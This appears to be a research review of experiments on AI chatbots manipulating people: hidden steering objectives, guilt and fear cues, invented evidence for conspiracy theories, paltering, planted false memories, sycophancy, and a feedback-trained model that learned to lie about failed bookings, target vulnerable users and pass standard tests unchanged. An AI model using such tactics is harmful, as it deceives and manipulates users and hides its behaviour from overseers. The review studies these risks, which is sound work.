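The larger study is Akbulut and colleagues' nine experiments, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of three countries. It had 10,101 participants (3,749 in the US, 3,590 in the UK and 2,762 in India). The finance version was the investment task. In the policy version, people discussed a national policy, such as replacing India's farm subsidies with a yearly cash payment, and the chatbot argued for or against it. Afterwards they could sign a petition and donate part of their bonus ($3 in the US) to a campaigning charity. In the health version, they compared two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one that worked faster and one that had fewer side effects. They could then give up part of their bonus for a trial pack.

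About a third of the participants read the one-sided cards (the card group). Another third talked to a chatbot that had only a hidden objective (the goal-only group), and the rest talked to one that also had instructions to use the eight manipulative cues, such as guilt, fear and false urgency (the tactics group).

The instructions clearly changed how the chatbot wrote. In the policy experiments, 30.3% of its replies to the tactics group contained at least one cue, compared with 8.8% for the goal-only group. Fear, maligning and guilt were the most common cues in both groups. Outcomes differed much less between the two groups. The table below shows the share of each group with each outcome, calculated from the published counts, with the odds ratio against the card group in brackets. "Strengthened" means that someone who was neutral or already leaned the chatbot's way moved at least half of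 the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. "Changed sides" covers people who started leaning the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | Goal only | Goal and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened their view | 47% | 55% (1.39) | 56% (1.46) |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% (1.83) | 49% (2.10) |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39% (1.25) | 40% (1.34) |
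| Policy: donated from their bonus | 12% | 15% (1.25) | 15% (1.25) |
| Finance: strengthened their view | 17% | 42% (3.53) | 49% (4.76) |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% (3.05) | 65% (3.44) |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% (1.16) | 20% (1.20) |
| Finance: staked their bonus | 52% | 60% (1.38) | 62% (1.52) |
| Health: strengthened their view | 58% | 50% (0.73) | 59% (1.04) |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% (0.79) | 55% (1.42) |
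| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% (1.05) | 21% (1.07) |
| Health: paid for a trial pack | 10% | 10% (1.02) | 11% (1.16) |

The tactics group and the goal-only group differed by more than chance would explain on only three of the 12 outcomes: strengthened views in finance, and both measures of belief in health. The instructions to manipulate made no detectable difference on the six behavioral outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that more manipulative cues do not necessarily make manipulation more successful.

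That conclusion is sound, but the table doesn't show that tactics do nothing. In all 12 rows the tactics group did at least as well as the goal-only group, which would be surprising if the instructions were useless, although the rows are not independent because the same people appear in several of them. On policy, 49% of the tactics group changed sides compared with 46% of the goal-only group, and the margin of error on that gap runs from about −3 to 10 percentage points. A company might well think guilt worth using if it won three extra customers per hundred conversations.

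The goal-only chatbot used manipulative cues in about one reply in 11, although nobody had asked it to, so the comparison was not between manipulation and none. Akbulut and colleagues also ran simulated conversations, in which a chatbot told simply to help the user decide used such cues in 1.9% of replies. The figure was 22.3% when the chatbot had a goal to promote and 64.5% when it was told to manipulate. The goal alone was apparently enough to cause some manipulation. An experiment that compared heavy use of these tactics with none might therefore find a larger effect.

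The counts come from a language model and are rough. The model was right on about 95% of the clear-cut examples. On a harder set, mostly replies that an earlier version of the model had flagged, it matched human raters only 57% of the time. When experts labelled a small sample of the harder replies, they agreed with the model only a little more often than chance would predict, and with lay raters slightly less often than chance. Whether a warning about a policy exaggerates its dangers is often a matter of opinion. The true rate in the tactics group could be well above or below 30%, though the gap between the groups is probably too wide to be a counting error.

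### When one of the options is plainly bad

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people three hypothetical problems, either about money or about emotional difficulties such as a conflict with someone. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones, whereas nobody in the larger DeepMind experiments faced an option that was clearly wrong for them. The harmful financial options were products that did not exist, were excessive for the person's needs, or would make the buyer dependent on them. The harmful emotional options were withdrawing, venting and self-blame.

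People rated the options, talked to one of three AI agents, and rated the options again. The neutral agent tried to help them. The hidden-objective agent had instructions to steer them covertly towards a harmful option. The third agent had similar instructions plus a list of tactics from the psychological literature.

| Agent | Money: switched to a harmful option | Money: switched to the best option | Emotions: switched to a harmful option | Emotions: switched to the best option |
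|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 31.7% | 12.8% | 28.2% |
| Hidden objective | 61.4% | 5.3% | 42.3% | 11.7% |
| Hidden objective and list of tactics | 59.6% | 4.4% | 41.5% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different financial figures, including 35.8% for the neutral agent. The figures in the table are the ones that match the effect sizes in the paper.)

Giving the chatbot a hidden objective more than doubled the rate at which people switched to a harmful choice on money problems, and more than tripled it on emotional ones. Adding a list of tactics did not raise the rates further. Sabour and colleagues conclude that manipulation could become widespread because whoever runs the chatbot needs no expertise and only has to give it an objective.

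The evidence for the first half of the result is much stronger than for the second. With six groups of about 39 people, the study could easily detect a gap of 30 percentage points between an agent that helps and one that steers. But the margin of error on the difference between the two steering agents is at least 12 points either way, so the study could have missed a useful gain from the tactics.

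People's ratings of the options were more mixed than their choices. On money problems, the agent with the list raised ratings of the option it was promoting by 0.68 standard deviations compared with the neutral agent, and the agent without the list by 0.48. On emotional problems the order reversed, with increases of 0.34 for the agent with the list and 0.56 for the agent without it. Perhaps the tactics work better on money problems than on emotional ones, but with groups this small the reversal may well be noise.

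The agent without the list was told to influence people covertly and was free to think of its own tactics, so it is also a stretch to say it had only a hidden objective. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people manipulate each other, and a list of standard techniques may add little to what the agent could already come up with.

### Which tactics did the chatbots use?

The agent with the list rarely used pressure. On money problems, 29.8% of its replies appealed to pleasure, 23.1% used diversion and 15.8% offered justifications. Only 3.0% used urgency and 2.4% used guilt. On emotional problems, appeals to pleasure rose to 45.8% of replies and guilt to 5.1%, while urgency fell to 0.3%. Sabour and colleagues describe this as the agent tailoring its approach to the situation.

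The study let a model choose freely from a list of tactics, and the model mostly chose the pleasant ones, so the null result provides almost no evidence about guilt or false urgency. Commercial chatbots' extensive training to be polite and agreeable may explain the preference, though the study did not test this. The DeepMind chatbot relied more on fear, maligning and guilt, but its instructions named eight unpleasant cues and did not mention charm.

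The best evidence on individual pressure tactics comes from correlations in the DeepMind policy experiments. Akbulut and colleagues checked whether people's beliefs and behaviour changed more or less when a given cue appeared somewhere in their conversation. Appeals to fear or guilt were associated with less change in both. Maligning an out-group and casting doubt on the people and institutions around the person were each associated with more change in beliefs.

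An appealing psychological explanation is that a guilt trip is aimed at the listener and easy to recognise, so persuasion knowledge and reactance should both work against it. If a chatbot tells Nadia that a caring mother would have invested by now, she may feel insulted. But if it tells her that high-street banks keep customers in poor accounts because it suits them, the remark comes across as useful information and makes her less likely to believe the bank when it disagrees with the chatbot.

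But the correlations aren't enough to support this explanation, because nobody randomly assigned the cues. If the chatbot used guilt and fear only on people who kept refusing, both would be correlated with failure even if they made refusal slightly less likely.

The topic could also explain part of the pattern. One argument for reforming India's farm subsidies is that middlemen illegally divert cheap fertiliser to factories, so a chatbot arguing for reform has an obvious group to blame. If people are also easier to persuade on that policy than on others, maligning will look effective even if it isn't. Conversation length could also play a part, because a longer exchange gives any cue more chances to appear and the chatbot more time to make its case.

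These results could also be due to chance. Akbulut and colleagues tested several cues against four outcomes and did not correct for the number of tests. At the threshold they used, about one test in 20 would come out positive even if there were no real associations. They have also revised these results once, after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

An experiment could settle the matter by randomly assigning one cue at a time, but neither study did this. For example, one group would get a guilt trip in the third message whatever they had written, another would get a warning meant to frighten them, and a third would get neither. False urgency has the least evidence. Akbulut and colleagues do not describe an association for it, and the agent in the smaller study hardly used it.

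### Money, health and nationality

By odds ratio, the DeepMind chatbot was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but some of that difference comes from the cards it was compared with. Only 17% of people strengthened their view after reading the finance cards, compared with 47% for policy and 58% for health. In the tactics group the shares were much closer together, and finance was still the lowest, at 49%, compared with 56% for policy and 59% for health. The odds ratio for strengthened views in finance was 4.76, mainly because the finance cards were so weak.

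The finance cards presented analysts' views, and the policy cards claimed to summarise opinions from top search results. The health cards were supposedly reviews by people who had tried the supplements, including one who was "out cold in 15 minutes". This style may be why the health cards were the most persuasive.

The weak cards don't explain everything, though. Among people who started on the opposite side, the cards were about equally effective, converting 35% in finance and 31% in policy, but the chatbots converted 62% to 65% in finance and only 46% to 49% in policy. People probably hold firmer views on national policies than on two funds they have just heard of. Some of the change in finance may also have been ordinary learning, since a chatbot, unlike a card, can explain how a fund works to someone who is confused.

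In health, the goal-only chatbot did worse than the cards at strengthening people's views. Participants rated its knowledge 2.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.1 in finance and 4.3 in policy, and found it repetitive. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's built-in caution about health made it stick closely to the information in its instructions.

This matters because the instructions to manipulate seemed to help most in health, where they raised the share of people who changed sides from 41% to 55%. But they also raised the chatbot's score for knowledge to 3.3 and for helpfulness from 2.7 to 3.2. Guilt and fear may work well on people choosing a sleeping tablet, or the longer instructions may have made a dull chatbot more engaging. Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy experiments, where they had checked the counting method, so we don't know whether the health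 chatbot used more of them.

Sabour and colleagues also found that people switched to a harmful option more often on money problems (49.4% of cases across all three agents) than on emotional ones (32.2%). The researchers suggest that people place too much trust in an AI's objectivity when numbers are involved, but trust their own intuition about relationships. However, the financial problems may just have been harder, and people about equally easy to steer on both. People made more harmful switches on money problems even after talking to the neutral agent. Compared with that agent, the hidden-objective agent raised harmful switches by 33 percentage points on money problems and 30 on emotional ones.

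Nationality made a difference in the DeepMind experiments, though it is less clear which outcomes it affected. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US on 22 of 24 comparisons, while more than half of the comparisons between the UK and the US showed no clear difference. In policy and health, Indian participants were more willing to make commitments and give up part of their bonus, even though fewer of them had strengthened their beliefs. American participants were more likely than British ones to strengthen their views on policy and to donate.

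Akbulut and colleagues sensibly take this as a warning that findings from one country may not hold in another. But these comparisons do not show that manipulation by a chatbot works better or worse in India, because they pooled participants from all the conditions, including those who only read cards. They show only how often people in each country changed their minds or spent their bonus. The same pattern could appear if the bonus was worth more to people in one country than in another, or if people in one country agree more readily to a researcher's request.

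### Does manipulative wording predict a change of mind?

*The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026) examined whether conversations with more manipulative wording change people's minds more, as they should if pressure tactics are the main cause of persuasion. The study, known as PUPPET after its classification of manipulation, included 1,035 people in the US and UK. Each participant picked an everyday question they might plausibly ask a chatbot, such as "Should I start investing?" or "Can companies be trusted with my data?" They rated a related statement from 0 to 100, talked to GPT-4o for five to ten turns, and rated the statement again.

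The study had six conditions. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, a benign one or none, each with or without a profile of the person. On spending, for example, the harmful objective was to push premium products and unnecessary purchases, and the benign one was to point out cheaper options. For someone who felt lonely, the harmful objective was to make them rely on the chatbot, and the benign one was to encourage independence from it.

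Beliefs moved by 15.7 points on average, counting moves in either direction. Shen and colleagues then had GPT-4o score every conversation, using prompts from earlier projects on detecting manipulation, deception and unethical persuasion. Eight of the nine scores, including those for truthfulness, fairness and the presence of any unethical persuasion strategy, had essentially no relationship with the size of the belief shift (correlations between −0.05 and 0.04). The ninth, a general rating of how persuasive the chatbot was, had a correlation of 0.137, which would account for only about 2% of the differences in belief shift between people.

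This fits with the DeepMind finding that how often a model uses manipulative tactics doesn't always predict how well it manipulates people, but it doesn't prove that the tactics are useless. The detectors may be bad at recognising manipulation by a friendly adviser, since one came from research on film dialogue and another from research on courtroom transcripts. GPT-4o was also judging its own conversations, and may have missed manipulation in them. A single rating on a slider is a noisy measure, which would weaken any correlation. And because the manipulative versions of the chatbot combined a hidden objective with tactics, the study cannot separate their effects.

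Shen and colleagues next had four language models predict each person's final rating from the conversation. The predicted shifts correlated with the real ones at between 0.38 and 0.46, far better than the detectors did. The average error was between 14.3 and 16.6 points, depending on the model and on whether it had the person's profile. Predicting no change for everyone would have given an average error of 15.7 points. The models could therefore tell to some extent whose ratings had moved more, but most were no better at predicting the size of the shift than if they had assumed no change.

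According to the abstract, the models systematically underestimate how much people change, but the detailed results are mixed. GPT-4o underestimated the change slightly, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1-70B overestimated it. Llama's predictions were especially poor for chatbots with harmful objectives, whose effect it overestimated.

A company has good reason to scan its chatbot's replies for guilt trips and false deadlines, since these are a process harm whether or not they work. But a low count would not show that the chatbot isn't changing its users' beliefs. To measure that, the company would have to ask users what they believe before and after they talk to the chatbot.

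### How much do tactics add to a hidden objective?

Most of the effect in these studies came from giving the chatbot an objective. In the policy experiments, the goal-only chatbot converted about 14 more of every 100 opponents than the cards did, and instructions to manipulate added about three. In finance, the goal added 27 and the instructions again added about three. In the smaller study, the hidden objective raised harmful switches by about 30 percentage points, and the list of tactics lowered them by one or two, well within the margin of error. Health was the exception, since the goal-only chatbot did worse than the cards and did better than them only when it was also instructed to manipulate.

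One likely reason is that a chatbot with a goal has powerful and more respectable methods. It can choose favourable facts, leave out inconvenient ones and answer each objection as it comes up. A guilt trip takes up space in a reply that could have gone to another argument.

Tactics can also make people suspect the chatbot's motives. On money problems in the smaller study, 13.2% of people who talked to the hidden-objective agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being prompted, compared with 28.9% when the agent had the list of tactics. That is about five people versus 11, so the difference could be chance, but it is what persuasion knowledge would predict. The suspicion the tactics caused may have cancelled out any gain from them.

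For someone like Nadia, the company's fee on the fund therefore matters more than whether the chatbot plays on her guilt. A rule against guilt trips would protect her from one kind of disrespect but leave most of the influence in place. It would also do little to stop a company that told its chatbot to promote the fund without ever intending to manipulate anyone.

These findings come from single conversations between strangers about matters that participants had little reason to worry about. Guilt probably depends on a relationship, and it may work much better in a companion app whose user has grown attached to the character. False urgency depends on the person having something to lose. A fraudster can cause panic by claiming that someone's bank account will be emptied within the hour, but few study participants would mind much if an invented fund sold out.

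## How well do false claims and misleading explanations work?

Lying helps an AI persuader mainly when its case is false. Chatbots allowed to invent evidence have talked people into conspiracy theories about as well as they have talked people out of them. When researchers told a chatbot to stick to the truth, it lost about two thirds of its power to promote a conspiracy theory but little or none of its power to argue against one. These results are recent. At the end of 2024, Jones and Bergen's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* still listed how much models rely on deception as perhaps the most important open question about how they persuade.

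### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced belief in conspiracy theories. Their study could not show whether the chatbot succeeded because it was arguing for the truth. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) by having chatbots argue both for and against conspiracy theories.

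The four experiments included 3,996 Americans. To take part, each person had to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rate it between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). This gave a chatbot about as much room to raise the rating as to lower it. A computer then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued either for or against the theory. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false.

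| Model | Change in belief when it argued for the theory | Change when it argued against | False claims when it argued for the theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 27% |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 23% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 41% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 89% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82% |

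For the first two versions of GPT-4o, the average difference between arguing for and against a theory could easily be chance. Safeguards hardly mattered, since the standard version tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations, as often as the version without safeguards. Large shifts, however, were more common when the chatbot argued for the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when it argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued in favour.

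People did not seem to sense that something was wrong. In the first two experiments, they gave the chatbot that promoted the theory higher marks for the strength of its arguments and for telling them something new, and they also found it less adversarial. It was, after all, agreeing with something they already half believed. (An analysis that pools all four experiments found higher ratings for the chatbot that argued against the theory, and the paper does not reconcile the two results.)

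A fourth new model, GPT-5.2, was allowed to invent evidence like the others, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21% of conversations. It mostly argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Arguments for and against the theory had less even effects on what people would say in public than on what they believed. In the last experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. Arguments against the theory cut the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points. With the three models that complied with the task, arguments for the theory raised that share by only 4 to 9 points, and each of those increases could be due to chance. People may be more careful about what they say publicly than about what they privately suspect, but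 nobody in the experiment actually posted anything.

### What an accuracy instruction and a correction changed

The third row of the table comes from an experiment in which researchers instructed GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory, often because it started laying out the facts and ended up arguing against it. When it did argue for the theory, it still had only 64% of the standard model's effect.

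Costello and colleagues tested the instruction on a separately recruited group, so the comparison with standard GPT-4o was not randomised. This group was about 11 years younger on average than the people in the earlier experiments, but age did not predict how much people's views changed, so the difference probably matters little. Such an instruction also protects people only if the company wants to be honest, because anyone who controls the instructions can delete it.

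Corrections worked well too. Everyone whose chatbot had promoted a theory read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a second chatbot, which had the transcript of the first conversation and rebutted the false claims one by one. On average, belief fell by 19.2 points in the first experiment and 15.4 in the second, which left people slightly more sceptical than when they started. One participant's belief that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour had risen from 49 to 99, and fell to 10 after the correction.

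The correction did not fully undo the lies. People who heard only the case against their theory ended up 12 to 13 points below where they started, while those who heard the lies and then the correction ended up only 3 to 6 points below. The correction was also about as good as a correction can be, since it arrived within minutes and came from a system that had access to exactly what the first chatbot had written. Costello and colleagues took the final rating straight afterwards, so we don't know how long the effect lasts.

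### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A quiz answer is either right or wrong, whereas belief in a conspiracy theory is a matter of degree. For *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025, often cited as Schoenegger and colleagues) recruited 888 people to answer ten two-option questions. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a human persuader. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned a bonus for right answers, and human persuaders earned one for persuading them. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

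A follow-up replaced Claude with DeepSeek v3 and the forecasting questions with ones about finance and conspiracy theories. The table gives the change in the percentage of right answers, compared with people who took the same quiz alone.

| Persuader | Argued for the right answer | Argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid humans | +7.8 | −7.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +12.2 | −15.1 |
| DeepSeek v3 | +8.3 | −17.5 |

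Both models lowered accuracy more by lying than they raised it by telling the truth, partly because accuracy had more room to fall than to rise. People working alone in the first study already got 70% of the answers right, so an honest persuader could add at most 30 percentage points, while a dishonest one could take away 70. Claude achieved about 41% of the possible gain and 22% of the possible loss, and DeepSeek achieved 34% and 23%. By this measure, honest persuasion worked better, presumably because people sometimes knew the answer. The conspiracy experiments selected people who were unsure, so prior knowledge helped honest persuasion less there.

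Claude's influence also declined over the course of the quiz. On the first question, people followed its advice about 13 percentage points more often than a human's, and this lead shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had seen it argue for an answer they were confident was wrong, they followed its advice 60% of the time, compared with 73% otherwise. There was no such drop for human persuaders. A quiz makes this kind of learning easy, because everyone knows some of the answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a single unfamiliar subject may never notice that it is wrong.

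### Invented evidence

In the conspiracy experiments, standard GPT-4o made about 13 checkable claims per conversation, and roughly three of them were false when it argued for the theory. But making up more evidence does not seem to persuade more people. Claude Opus 4.6 made false claims half as often as Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 and was at least as good at promoting conspiracy theories. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but telling a model to make facts up also gave it no advantage in the 2025 political experiments. Perhaps making up evidence helps only when a model runs out of true evidence, which happens sooner when it argues for something false.

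Readers can catch some made-up claims during the conversation. *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* (Yeo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a message that defended AI companions for teenagers by citing safety protocols that did not exist. A web search would probably have exposed this, because real protocols should have left a public record.

Other invented claims are harder to check. They may come without a source or concern supposedly secret documents, as evidence for conspiracy theories often does. Asking the chatbot for proof doesn't help much, because it can also invent details such as a study's authors. As in the political conversations, people also had little time to check claims, since half of the conversations with standard GPT-4o lasted less than six minutes.

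### True facts, chosen selectively

Researchers use the term "paltering" for using true statements to create a false impression. A chatbot would be paltering if it told Nadia, truthfully, that the fund beat her bank account in eight of the past ten years but left out that the fund lost a fifth of its value in one of the other two.

Paltering may explain why GPT-4o could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when instructed to be accurate. Costello and colleagues found that, among the conversations in which standard GPT-4o argued for a theory, the most accurate quarter raised belief by 11.5 points, almost exactly as much as the average. The comparison isn't randomised, and theories with more truth in them may have led to more accurate conversations. Even so, it suggests that a fact-checker going through a transcript line by line could pass most of it and miss the deception.

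In an example from Yeo and colleagues, a message cited a study to claim that cultured meat would cut greenhouse gas emissions by 82% to 87%, but left out that reductions of this size are not yet technically feasible. Their study sorted 3,360 deceptive messages from four model families into eight strategies and tested the strategies on 602 people. Distorting information and exploiting uncertainty about the future were among the most effective, especially on people who disagreed with the message, though their views also had more room to shift toward it.

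Ten other participants thought aloud as they read. Some distrusted particular figures but still found the overall story plausible and were persuaded by it. Ten people are too few to show how common this is. If it is common, checking individual facts will protect people less than one might hope, because their opinions don't depend on any single fact.

During a conversation, a reader can check whether each fact is true but can't see what has been left out. Checking only makes an adviser who misleads with true statements look more trustworthy. Nadia could ask the chatbot for the strongest case against the fund. An honest chatbot would give it, but one with a hidden objective could reply with a few mild drawbacks, and she would need another source to learn about the bad year.

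### Faulty logic in a confident tone

Some explanations contain only true facts and leave out nothing important, but their conclusion doesn't follow. In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) studied how explanations affect belief in news headlines and trivia. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), covers only the 589 people who rated headlines.

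Participants rated 20 true or false statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI, and could then revise their ratings. Half of the feedback was wrong. Some people saw only a label, such as "This is TRUE", while others also saw a short explanation written by GPT-3. A wrong label alone raised belief in false headlines by about 0.7 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.7. Adding an explanation increased these effects by 0.3 and 0.7 points.

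Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because people who already doubt a false headline have more reason to change their rating when a deceptive AI disagrees with them than when an honest one agrees. One printed example from the trivia material is also wrong. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and calls it deceptive to say that the box is bright orange, which is the real colour of flight recorders. The main results don't depend on this item.

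Whether an explanation misled people depended partly on its logic. An explanation is logically valid if its truth would guarantee the conclusion. "No fund with a five-star rating has ever lost money, and this one has five stars, so it has never lost money" is valid, although the first part is false. "The company is 80 years old, so the fund is safe" is invalid, even if the company really is that old. People believed false headlines less when the deceptive explanation was invalid. When the AI tried to discredit a true headline, invalid logic made no clear difference.

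Logic is the one thing on this list that a reader can check without leaving the conversation. Nadia only has to ask whether the conclusion would follow if everything the chatbot wrote were true. She would catch the flaw in the argument from the company's age this way, but not the problem with the one about five-star funds, because she can't tell from the conversation whether its first claim is true.

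Confident wording may also make a chatbot more persuasive. Liu and colleagues looked for features of the text that might explain why Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders. Claude wrote about 70 words per question to the humans' 14, and it used more words such as "absolutely", "completely" and "definitely". When they analysed five features together, only these words of certainty explained a detectable part of Claude's lead, about 1.4 of 8 percentage points. They call this explanation tentative, and DeepSeek used such words even more often than Claude but was less persuasive overall. Because the same chatbot will argue just as firmly for a wrong answer, its confident wording doesn't help readers judge whether a claim is true.

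### Suggestion in a question

A question can plant a false belief without asserting anything. In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Three groups of 50 then answered 25 questions about it, five of which contained a false detail. One asked whether there was a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot. The first group filled in a form, the second answered a chatbot with a fixed script, and the third talked to a chatbot running on GPT-4. A control group of 50 went straight to the memory test.

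| Group | Planted details that people "remembered" soon afterwards | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No misleading questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

(The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, but it is the average share of the five planted details.)

Misleading questions were enough to create false memories, with no clear difference between a form and a scripted chatbot. The GPT-4 chatbot was also instructed to confirm the false details and contradict participants who answered correctly. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, it replied that this did not match "the records we have". The participant later reported seeing a tattoo. The GPT-4 chatbot's extra effect therefore came from its false feedback, so we can't conclude that conversation by itself distorts memory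 more than a form does.

Some of these answers may not have been memories. Participants believed they were talking to a police chatbot, and a person who trusts the police might agree that there was a tattoo without remembering one. A week later, people in the GPT-4 group were still more confident in their false answers than the control group, which suggests they weren't just being polite. But people can also keep believing for a week that something must have happened without remembering it.

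A careful reader can notice when a question takes something for granted. If the chatbot asks Nadia how she felt when her bank cut its interest rate last month, she can check her statements to see whether it did. But the witnesses in the experiment could not watch the video again, so they could check the question only against their memory, which the question may already have changed.

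## How do flattery and emotional attachment influence people?

A chatbot can also influence people through their feelings about it. One flattering conversation makes people more certain that they were right in a quarrel and more eager to use the chatbot again. A month of daily chats with a friendly chatbot makes people want to spend more time with it, but doesn't make them measurably happier or less lonely.

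### Flattery in a single conversation

Researchers used to measure sycophancy mainly as agreement with a user's mistaken claims. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied a broader form, in which a model approves of the user's actions or character. A model can flatter users this way even while contradicting them, as when Nadia writes that she thinks she treated her sister badly and the chatbot replies that she did what was right for herself.

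The study compared 11 models with human judgement and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. It used three collections of text:

- On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the asker's action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. The paper seems to mean percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.
- On 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where readers had voted that the writer was in the wrong, the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.
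- On 6,560 statements about harmful acts, such as lying about having sent a document, the models approved 47% of the time.

These rates leave out replies that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. For the typical model, only 885 replies to the everyday questions, fewer than a third, took a side. An ordinary user would therefore see open approval less often than the percentages suggest. The models tested, such as GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family, are also no longer current.

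Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans, comparing approving replies with disapproving ones. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom readers of the Reddit forum had blamed in a quarrel, then read a single reply. In the third, 800 people exchanged eight rounds of messages with a chatbot about a conflict from their own lives.

Approval from an AI made people feel more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale in imagined quarrels and by 1 point in their own. It also made them less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1 to 1.5 points in imagined quarrels and half a point in their own. When participants wrote to the other person, 50% of those who had received approval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. A warm, human-sounding style made no difference to these judgements, so the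 approval seems to have mattered more than the tone. The approving replies were less likely to mention how the other person might see things.

People still preferred the approving AI. They rated its replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted it more, and in the live chats were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. Many described it as objective or fair. In the imagined quarrels, people preferred the advice that served them worse. The live chats are harder to judge, because nobody heard the other side of the story and some participants may have been right not to apologise.

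The experiments had no neutral condition. When the researchers tried neutral replies, people often read them as approval. So it is unclear how much of the gap came from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them think again.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) suggests that ordinary chatbots can be sycophantic without polarising people's choices. The study gave people 30 decision tasks and a chatbot with instructions meant to resemble ChatGPT's. The chatbot was sycophantic on average, as 85% of 249 surveyed experts had predicted, but talking to it made people's choices less polarised. This may be because a chatbot can favour a user's view and still raise considerations the user had missed.

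### Three weeks of flattery

Flattery may also change how people feel about their friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports five studies with 3,075 participants. One lasted three weeks, and by the end participants were nearly as likely to take a personal problem to a sycophantic AI as to close friends and family. They were also less satisfied with their real-life social interactions.

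When the participants could choose between response styles, most picked the sycophantic one. It made them feel most understood, though they didn't think its advice was better. A friend who sometimes disagrees or is busy may compare badly with software that is always available and approving.

People can recognise flattery when someone asks them to rate it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than the others by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference. But recognising flattery doesn't always make people stop chatting with the AI. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed online discussions by users who had noticed it. Some stopped chatting and used the AI only for practical tasks. Others blamed its training or the company's wish to keep them engaged, and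 one wrote that people begin to accept the flattery out of loneliness.

### What happens when developers train on approval

If users like flattery, a developer who trains a model on their ratings may unintentionally make it more flattering. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how far this could go. A small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, answered requests, and a second model played the user and rated the answers. The researchers trained the first model towards the highest-rated answers and away from the lowest-rated ones, then repeated the cycle.

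Harmful behaviour appeared within a few cycles. The model learned to tell users that a failed booking had gone through, because they could not see the error and disliked hearing about it. It also learned to agree with extreme political views and, in therapy-like conversations, to encourage drug use, violence and theft when users wanted approval for them.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged them, while still giving everyone else sensible advice. One printed example describes the user as gullible, but the model also found its targets without such a direct hint. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no change in this model, presumably because their prompts did not resemble those of the vulnerable 2%.

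Two remedies worked only partly. Adding ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the data, although it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead talked users out of booking, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination.

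This kind of training can produce manipulation in simulations that researchers designed to allow it, but the simulations don't show how often real users reward manipulation or whether commercial models behave this way.

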